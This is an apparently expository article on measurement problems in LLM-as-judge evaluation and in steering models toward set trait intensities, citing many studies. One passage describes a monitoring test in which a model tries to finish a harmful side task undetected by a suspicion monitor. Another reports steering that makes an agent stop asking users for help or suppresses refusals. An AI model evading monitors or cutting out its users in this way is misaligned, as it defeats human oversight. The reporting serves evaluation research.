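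The models also used some response options in ways that don't fit a graded scale. A response threshold is the point at which two neighbouring categories are equally likely, so the threshold for "strongly agree" should be higher than the one for "agree". For the questions about dehumanising, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in no consistent order. Suppose a question has three categories, with the lower threshold at 1 logit and the upper threshold at 0. Halfway between the thresholds, the categories have probabilities of 38%, 23% and 38%. The middle category is never the most likely answer at any point on the scale, so raters mostly go straight from the bottom category to the top one.

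The models agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but high agreement doesn't show that the categories work as a scale, because raters who all skip the same category can still agree perfectly. Human raters had trouble with these categories too, so Kennedy and colleagues merged some of them.

*Rating the Raters* also placed the models on the human scale, using 70 comments each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models had lower severity than the median human, meaning that they assigned hateful categories more readily. A single correction per model wouldn't fix this, because the difference varied between questions. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity differed significantly from its general level. All nine models labelled comments as hate speech even more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were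 mostly less ready to label them as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide.

Reversing the order of the ten questions made most models more severe judges. The increase was significant only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reversal divided the odds of choosing the next higher category by 1.84, so a 50% chance would fall to 35%.

The models' severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine models assigned hateful categories to comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and they generally did so less readily for comments about gay people. The departure from general severity was statistically significant in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, though with thousands of comments even small departures can be significant. Because the analysis takes the human scores as given, it shows that people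 and models judge comments about these groups differently, but not which of them is mistaken.

The judges in both studies were more critical than people. They found more hate in comments and, in 29 of the 33 configurations that Lyu and Thompson tested, more fault with answers. However, their severity differed from people's in opposite directions, because these judges had a lower threshold for assigning the next higher category of hatefulness and a higher threshold for assigning the next higher category of quality. A correction for severity learned on one attribute could therefore make scores for another attribute worse.

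### Response scales and prompts

A judge's scores also depend on the response scale given in the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate 521 sentences for toxicity and 501 for sentiment. They tested each model with every combination of four response scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of prompt detail, for a total of 120 judge designs per attribute. They converted all scores linearly to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 15 people for toxicity and 10 for sentiment.

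Most designs gave average scores close to the human average. The difference was 0.16 points for toxicity and 0.07 for sentiment (0.11 overall). Scores for individual sentences were further off, with an average error of more than half a point in 83% of the toxicity designs.

Changing only the response scale moved a toxicity judge's mean rating by 0.19 points on average and by up to 0.93. The main cause was the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points. Adding 4 converts this scale to the one from 1 to 7, so the two are mathematically interchangeable. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that judges read 0 as "neutral" and give it to harmless sentences, which the conversion then places at 4, the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that described what each number meant reduced the problem. Without the scale from −3 to 3, the choice of scale moved the mean by only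 0.07 points.

The choice of judge model could change the average toxicity score by up to 0.53 points. Which model agreed most closely with people depended on the scale and prompt. Six of the ten models came first in at least one of the twelve combinations, and GLM-5.3 came first in four and ninth in two. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced the deviation from the human average by about 35%.

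Vaugrante and Hagendorff also rescaled Perspective's scores from 0–1 to 1–7 and report that it underrated toxicity by 0.82 points. That comparison treats the scores, which are probabilities, as measures of intensity, so a gap of this size doesn't show that Perspective was wrong.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six older models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for scores from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the same items on all three scales. The table shows the absolute agreement between the students' average and the models' average, as an intraclass correlation:

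| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the scale from 0 to 5, but the evidence for it is weak. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and the students' ratings could also change with the scale, so the differences between scales may not come from the models. The differences between attributes are much larger and more convincing, and they also appear when each judge is compared with itself. After linear conversion, a judge's scores on the three scales had an average agreement of 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement may be random variation, since the judges ran at a temperature of 1.

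The number of criteria in a prompt can change a judge's scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Asking about one criterion at a time instead of all five changed the scores dramatically but left the models being judged in the same order. Scores for different criteria often had rank correlations above 0.93, so they may mostly reflect one overall impression. If so, the conciseness score has little to do with conciseness. The judges were weak by current standards (the best known was GPT-4o-mini), and newer ones may separate the criteria better.

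The small errors for toxicity are compatible with the large ones for workplace answers. A judge can often recognise a toxic sentence from the sentence alone, but deciding whether a paralegal could use a case summary requires knowledge of the job. Good agreement on toxicity is therefore weak evidence that a judge shares the human scale for helpfulness.

### Self-preference

If a judge favours its own outputs or those of related models, its scores aren't comparable between the models it judges. A judge that is equally strict with all models lowers their average scores by about the same amount, but favouritism changes the differences between those averages.

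To test whether a model favours Claude, Anthropic has it grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour. It tells the model either that Claude produced the transcript or that another company's model did, and compares the scores. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that the author was Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

A bias of 0.1 would matter little in most comparisons, but some differences between models are also small. In the earlier audit that *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises, Mythos Preview averaged about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, 0.05 above the lowest possible score. The bias would still have little effect there if it were limited to bad transcripts. If these made up 5% of the total, a bias of 0.1 on each would change the average by 0.005.

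However, the test changes only the label on a transcript, so it wouldn't detect a judge that favours a familiar style of writing or reasoning without being told who the author is. The summary of the earlier audit reports no evidence of self-favouring, because the trends in the scores were the same whichever of two models acted as investigator. This is reassuring about the investigators, but it doesn't test whether the judge favours its own outputs.

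In a separate experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a possible case of a judge favoring a model from its own company. Judges were given the right answers to hard exam questions and marked a model's answers as correct or incorrect. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong answers it marked as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same company, wrote all the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient toward any model's answers.

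Using two judges and two sets of answers would help separate these explanations. Suppose that judge 1 gives its own model's answers an average of 7.0 and a rival's 6.5, while judge 2, made by the rival, gives them 6.0 and 6.2. Judge 1 scores its own model's answers 0.5 higher than the rival's, and judge 2 scores those same answers 0.2 lower, so the two judges differ by 0.7. Neither the quality of the answers nor a constant difference in strictness can explain this gap, because both cancel out in the subtraction. Human ratings of the same answers would then be needed to show which judge is biased. The calculation also requires equal intervals, since it compares a difference near 7 with one near 6.

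### When the judge changes

Developers replace their judges as better models appear, and a new judge may have a different severity. *Rating the Raters* found large differences in severity even between models from the same provider. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher severity for hate speech (a correlation of 0.52). A developer who upgrades the judge along with the chatbot may therefore see hate speech scores fall even if the new chatbot produces just as much hate speech as the old one. If the new judge's severity is one logit higher, for example, a comment that the old judge labelled hateful half the time gets the label only 27% of the time. Feuer and colleagues add that a judge's behaviour can drift over time, so a benchmark needs periodic checks.

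The *System Card* gives an example of such an upgrade. In one test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without being detected by a monitor, a second model that scores how suspicious its behavior is. Anthropic replaced the monitor with Claude Opus 4.8. The share of attempts that go undetected depends on how readily the monitor gives high suspicion scores, so the new figures can't be compared with those in earlier cards. Figures within the new card are comparable because the same monitor scored every model.

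Parts of an instrument other than the judge can also change. The behavioural audit grew from about 1,150 scenarios in April 2026 to about 2,100 in September, so even with an identical judge, a fall in the average from 1.4 to 1.3 between those months would not show that models had improved.

To link the old judge's scale to the new one's, researchers can score a set of old outputs, from several models and kinds of task, with both judges.

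### Whether a fixed judge is consistent enough

Many developers only want to know which of two models is better. For that, the judge arguably needn't share the human scale, as long as it scores both models with the same prompt. Suppose its score for an output with quality θ is a + bθ plus random noise, where b is positive and a and b are the same for every output. The difference between two models' average scores is then b times the difference in their average quality. The constant a, which would include the three points by which Opus 4.7 underrated workplace answers, cancels out.

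Lyu and Thompson found evidence that judges are this consistent on similar material. When they repeated their comparison with new tasks and workers, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings were again 1.41 points below the workers', and GPT-5.4-mini's were 2.49 points below, compared with 2.50 the first time. Using the same judge throughout is therefore much better than changing it between comparisons.

But the formula assumes that scores rise linearly with quality. If they don't, average scores can rank two models in the wrong order, as with any merely ordinal scores, even when the same judge scores every output.

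The formula also assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote the output. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten claims each. It credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they didn't contain and missed only 0.1% of those they did. The errors were also unevenly spread, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. The following calculation shows what such errors could do to a comparison. Model A's answers contain 60% of the required claims and model B's contain 50%:

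| Share of missing claims that the judge credits | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4% for both models | 64.1% | 55.2% |
| 10.4% for A, 30% for B | 64.1% | 65.0% |

If the judge is equally lenient with both models, the gap shrinks slightly but the order is still right. If B happens to leave out the claims on which the judge is most lenient, B overtakes A. The judge is the same for both models, and rerunning it would produce nearly the same wrong result.

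Reliability statistics can't rule this out because, as Zhu points out, with one judge and one prompt the judge's repeated errors are indistinguishable from real differences between answers. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. Varying the prompt would show how much the verdicts depend on its wording, but checking whether the judge is right requires answers with known scores or human ratings.

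A fixed judge is therefore reasonable for comparing two versions of a model whose outputs are similar, especially if one version's scores dominate the other's, because then the spacing of the scale doesn't matter. It is a poor basis for comparing models from different companies by a few tenths of a point, or for deciding whether a model is good enough to release. A release decision depends on the level of a single model's score, so the judge's bias can't cancel as it can when two scores are subtracted.

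Developers can test whether a judge treats two models alike by having people rate outputs from both without knowing which model wrote them, and comparing the ratings of outputs that the judge scored the same. If people rate one model's outputs higher at equal judge scores, the judge is biased against that model. The test needs many ratings when people disagree as much as Lyu and Thompson's workers and judges did. With a standard deviation of 1.85 points around the calibrated scores, detecting a bias of 0.3 points with 80% power at the 5% level would require about 600 ratings per model.

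## Asking a model for a chosen intensity

Some researchers want to request a trait at a set level, such as a sycophancy of 40 out of 100. An experiment on how sycophancy affects users would need replies at several known levels. This requires more of a scale than ranking or filtering does. Someone who asks for 40 expects a level halfway between 20 and 60, and expects the same amount of sycophancy next month or from another model.

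### Strength, score and perceived intensity

The obvious method is to describe the level in the prompt, as in "slightly angry" or "very angry". The main alternative is steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. To steer towards joy, researchers usually take the average activations during joyful replies and subtract the average during other replies. They then add a multiple of the difference, v, to the activations h as the model writes:

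h ← h + αv

The strength α measures the size of the intervention, so α = 2 adds exactly twice as much as α = 1. The judge's score for the reply and the intensity that readers perceive are two further quantities. Suppose strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce judge scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and perceived intensity grows with the square of the score. The judge's score is then linear in strength, but the step from 3 to 4 adds more than twice as much perceived intensity as the step from 1 to 2. Researchers can plot judgments against steering strength, much as psychophysicists plot loudness against decibels, but in both cases equal steps in the cause may not produce equal steps in the effect.

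The relation between strength and output usually isn't a straight line either. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified language model that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. On one such curve, strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give probabilities of 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, so the last step adds only about a quarter as much as each earlier one. The position of the curve depends on the prompt, so the same strength can have a large effect on one prompt and a small effect on another. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting text, and for small strengths this damage grows with the square of the strength.

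Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven language models. They used a judge model to classify whether each reply contained the concept, and the share of replies containing it mostly followed an S-shape. That share is a probability, so it doesn't measure how joyful or evil the replies were.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that a judge's personality scores rose steadily with steering strength, and calls this "predictable linearity". But scores can rise steadily without rising in equal steps, as 1, 4, 9 and 16 do. The analysis also left out settings that made the model's text much less predictable, which may have hidden a collapse at high strengths. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to request different intensities of extraversion. Scores rose with the requested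 intensity for all three, but over different ranges, so a medium request may not produce the same level with each method.

### Ten evenly spaced levels

*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for requests that specify an intensity. It has 1,500 queries, 300 each for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. A model has to answer at ten levels, numbered 0 to 9.

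The researchers measured conciseness by counting words. For the other attributes, GPT-4 chose the more intense text in each pair, and the Elo algorithm, best known from chess, turned the choices into ratings. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores in another unit. A lead of 100 points (0.58 logits) means a 64% chance of being chosen. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is near 860, "I'm quite upset about this" near 1,572 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" near 2,134. Human annotators picked the higher-rated text about as often as the ratings predicted, over a wide range of rating gaps.

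The target rating for level c is

r = R_min + (c / 9) × (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the ends of the range that the researchers wanted to cover. A model that hits all ten targets therefore has equal steps in the log odds of GPT-4's choices. When Zhou and colleagues sorted texts into ten groups by anger, the first and last steps between neighbouring groups were 151 and 140 Elo points. Exponentiating the ratings, which leaves the predicted choices unchanged, makes the last step about 600 times the first. The human check supports the predicted choice rates, but it can't show which spacing is right for anger.

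The benchmark also shows that an adverb only loosely determines the intensity of a model's output. Zhou and colleagues tried 20 descriptions per attribute and kept the ten that worked best for each model. The best description for level 3 of formality was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "Neural" (presumably a misprint for "Neutral") for Llama-2-70B. The best descriptions were not always in the same order from one model to another. Compared with using its own descriptions, GPT-4's average errors were two to nine times as large with one fixed list, from "extremely not" to "extremely", and about two to three times as large with descriptions selected for other models. Newer models may interpret adverbs more uniformly, but a developer would have to check.

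### Calibrating requests against a judge

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, let researchers make requests in units of a judge's score. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, humour and evil, on three small open-weight models. The method works as follows:

1. A small added network learns to push the model's activations towards a trait. It has an adjustable strength from 0 to 3. Its training replies all express the trait, but none comes with a target level.
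2. The model answers ten calibration questions ten times each, at 13 different strengths. GPT-4.1-mini scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence.
3. Isotonic regression fits a never-falling curve to the average trait scores.
4. To serve a request for 60, the software inverts the curve and finds the smallest strength at which it reaches 60.
5. The model answers ten new questions at that strength, and the judge scores the replies.

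The questions and scoring rubrics come from Persona Vectors, a 2025 method for finding and steering character traits. Each score is a probability-weighted mean.

Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 produce average scores of 10, 36, 32 and 70. Isotonic regression doesn't let the curve fall, so it replaces 36 and 32 with their mean, 34. A requested score of 60 is 26/36 of the way from 34 to 70, so the software sets the strength to 1.5 + 0.5 × 26/36 = 1.86.

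For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, the results on new questions were:

| Requested score | Strength chosen | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 |

Raising the requested score from 40 to 60 took about half as much extra strength as raising it from 20 to 40 or from 60 to 80. Without the calibration curve, a user who set the strength halfway between two known levels could get a score far from the middle.

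Each model received 28 requests, four for each of the seven traits:

| Model | Mean error on reachable requests | Reachable requests | Reachable and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 points | 22 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 points | 20 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.7 points | 14 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

A request is reachable if it falls within the range of the fitted curve. Only one of the four optimism requests was reachable in each model. Strengths can't be negative, so the method can't lower a trait below its unsteered level. The mean errors exclude unreachable requests, and Gemma's is the smallest partly because it averages over the fewest requests. In the last column, the replies to new questions also had an average coherence of at least 75.

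Jin and colleagues show that researchers can choose an average score for new questions and usually come fairly close to it, as long as the model, trait and judge stay the same. When they trained the Qwen controller further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They could still request a score of 60, but they had to remeasure the curve relating strength to score.

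Equal steps in the requested score do not always produce equal steps in the judge's scores. When Jin and colleagues asked Qwen for hallucination scores of 40, 60 and 80, the means were 39.0, 55.6 and 61.3, so the first step was almost three times the second. Even if every request had been met exactly, equal steps in score might still be unequal steps in the trait. Suppose a second judge's score is always the first judge's score squared, then divided by 100. The same procedure could calibrate requests on the new scale, but a request for 50 would then produce replies that the first judge scores at about 71, if all the replies score the same. Isotonic regression assumes only that scores do not fall as strength rises, and nothing about the intervals between scores.

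Another judge could also score the same replies higher or lower, as happened with workplace answers. When Jin and colleagues used three newer models as judges to rescore replies from two steering methods, the methods didn't differ significantly in accuracy. That comparison doesn't show whether replies requested at 60 would average 60 with each judge. To test whether equal steps in the request produce equal changes in the replies, researchers could ask people whether replies change more between requests of 20 and 40 or between 60 and 80, as Westermann did with fear.

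### An average of 40 from very different replies

The number requested in *Persona Dosing* is an average score over questions and replies, and a single reply can score far from it. For one question, about whether modern architecture lacks charm, Jin and colleagues requested sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and got replies that scored 0.0, 26.6, 78.4 and 84.0. The reply at 20 called the question nuanced, and the reply at 80 began with "Oh, absolutely!"

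On another question, about smartphones and boredom, Llama's replies scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3. Replies to a request for 40 averaged 38.1 over all test questions, but the reply to that request here scored more than twice as much. Jin and colleagues chose the examples for readability, so we can't tell from them how often such misses occur, but the examples do show that we can't always see misses in an average. A mean of 40 could come from replies that are all moderately flattering, or from a mixture in which 47% score 85 and the rest score 0.

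In an experiment on flattery that used the mixture, raising the request from 40 to 60 would make fully sycophantic replies more common without making any of them more sycophantic. A researcher who wants moderate flattery should therefore look at the distribution of scores. Generating several replies and keeping those scored near 40 would give better control over individual replies, but only by one judge's standard.

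### Traits that peak, change abruptly or don't respond

A calibration curve is most useful if the trait increases with steering strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie. Trait scores typically rose with steering strength, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steeply. Stylistic features and personas such as "pirate" had the highest peaks, and public figures did worst.

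With a curve like that, two strengths can give the same score for different reasons. A sycophancy score of 30 may come from mildly flattering text before the peak, but from incoherent text after it. Choosing the smallest strength, as Jin and colleagues do, avoids the second case. So does checking coherence separately, since the trait score doesn't measure it.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found several kinds of response when steering an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. Yap counted the agent's actions in 50 scenarios:

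| Trait | Response to more steering |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | At strength 2, requests for the user's help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, while other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Above strength 5, tool use stopped. |
| Deference | The effect rose and then collapsed, with a narrow useful range. |
| Eagerness to use tools | Scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% at strength 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3. |
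| Persistence, risk-taking | Steering suppressed requests for help without replacing them with other actions. |

Tool calls can be counted directly, so a judge's uneven scale can't explain these shapes. Someone who tested eagerness only at strength 2 would think the steering worked backwards, although at strength 3 the agent made 4.26 calls per scenario instead of 1.34. Yap calls the change a phase transition but tested too few strengths to show how abrupt it is. All five steering vectors also mainly changed whether the agent acted alone or deferred to the user, so they weren't five separate controls.

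Some traits barely respond to steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, classified 53 traits in two models:

| | Already strong without steering | Steerable | Little or no usable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The last figure includes "evil", for which gpt-oss-20b refused to write the example replies needed to build a steering vector. The first column partly reflects the upper limit of the judge's scale. Zeng and colleagues put a trait in that column if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, however much stronger it becomes. They treat the labels as a coarse division and conclude that steering is more useful for diagnosing a model than for setting its traits to a chosen intensity.

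Steering towards a writing style also fails differently in different models. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), a Qwen model's text more often became incoherent, while a Llama model more often failed to show the style at all. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the least steerable styles in both.

### What readers perceived

Most studies of steering rely on automatic scores, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant read the outputs for one of 19 prompts and rated every text for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, using sliders from 0 to 7.

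The first two numerical columns below show how strongly readers perceived the emotion the researchers were steering towards. The next three show effect sizes (partial eta squared), calculated as the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the remaining error. The last shows the intraclass correlation for a single reader.

| Emotion | Mean, unsteered | Mean at 0.35 | Effect of target emotion | Effect of strength | Interaction | Agreement |
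|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 | 0.33 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.24 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

Readers noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. But the same strength had very different effects on different emotions, so a strength of 0.35 doesn't produce the same intensity for each one. Stronger steering didn't always increase the effect. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell.

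"Effect of target emotion" is large for disgust because readers saw much more disgust in texts steered towards it than in the others. "Effect of strength" averages over texts steered towards all six emotions, so it doesn't measure the effect of turning up disgust alone. Disgust and fear rose by almost the same amount when each was the target (4.1 and 4.0 points), although their effect sizes for strength are 0.291 and 0.113. The interaction shows whether the effect of strength on an emotion's ratings depends on the target. All these figures are calculated as if the slider's intervals were equal.

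Texts steered towards anger also seemed to express more disgust and sadness, those steered towards disgust more anger, and those steered towards fear more sadness. A request for "anger at 3" may therefore also change how much disgust readers perceive, in which case an experimenter couldn't attribute the readers' reactions to anger alone.

An automatic emotion classifier mostly showed less spillover. Its average scores correlated with readers' averages at 0.97 or more for disgust, fear and sadness, but only 0.16 for surprise. Diallo and colleagues suggest that the classifier is more selective than people. A simpler explanation is that it divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so when one rises the others must fall on average, whereas readers could raise several sliders at once. The classifier's scores are also probabilities, not intensities, so they could approach 1 for disgust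 and fear while readers' averages stayed below 5 out of 7.

Readers often rated the same text very differently. For fear, only 36% of the variance in single ratings came from differences between texts. Averaging ten readers' ratings raised the intraclass correlation to between 0.71 and 0.87 for the five emotions that responded to steering. The average is therefore fairly repeatable, but a text with an average rating of 4 may seem much milder or stronger to any one reader.

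Strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility (0.488) than on any emotion. For most emotions, text quality began to decline at a strength of 0.15 to 0.20. At higher strengths, the texts that readers rated differed in clarity as well as emotion.

### From chat to agents

Developers often choose a steering strength in ordinary chat and then use the model as an agent. The change in the effect of steering can be summarised as a gain ratio, which is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, argues that no single ratio can describe this change, although a ratio of 2 seems to mean that agents are twice as sensitive.

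Suppose steering can raise the share of replies with some behaviour by up to 80 percentage points. In chat it takes a strength of 10 to reach half of that, while the agent needs only 6. If both curves have the same S-shape, the effects might be:

| Strength | Effect in chat (points) | Effect in agent (points) | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 14.2 | 40.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 71.1 | 77.9 | 1.1 |

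The same shift of the curve produces a ratio of 4.2 or 1.1, depending on the strength at which one measures it. A ratio of 1.1 at strength 20 could also mean that the curve hasn't shifted but every effect is 10% larger. A single ratio therefore can't distinguish what pharmacologists call a change in potency (how much is needed to produce a given effect) from a change in efficacy (how large the effect can get).

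Pinto measured whole curves for eight combinations of a model and a type of steering, such as suppressing refusals. In all five combinations where the gain ratio could be tested, it was above 1 at one strength and below 1 at another. In one case it ranged from 3.9 down to 0.59, so the same model would count as either more or less sensitive as an agent, depending on the steering strength. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had ratios close to 1 at the strengths compared (1.00 and 1.04), but Llama needed more steering as an agent than in chat, while Qwen needed less.

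Pinto proposes reporting the change in the strength that gives half the maximum effect. From chat to agent, that strength fell from 2,320 to 1,434 for Gemma-3-12B and from 33.0 to 20.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each model has its own unit of strength, so the first drop is not meaningfully larger even though its number is about 70 times as large. In relative terms the changes are nearly identical, because each agent needs about 62% of the strength needed in chat.

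This measure has limits too. Only Llama clearly needed more steering as an agent than in chat, and that result was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. In three of the five cases, the curve's shape changed as well as its position. Pinto excluded one case because the text had become incoherent and the fitted curve got the direction of the difference wrong. The fit implied that the agent needed 20.4 units more steering than in chat, while the observed halfway points implied 3.6 units less.

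Half the maximum effect is well defined in Pinto's data because the outcome is a share of replies. If the outcome were a judge's score from 0 to 100, "half" would be well defined only if the scale's intervals were equal. A developer can avoid that assumption by finding the agent strength at which the median score matches the median in chat. Recoding the scores would not change which strengths match, as long as it preserved their order.
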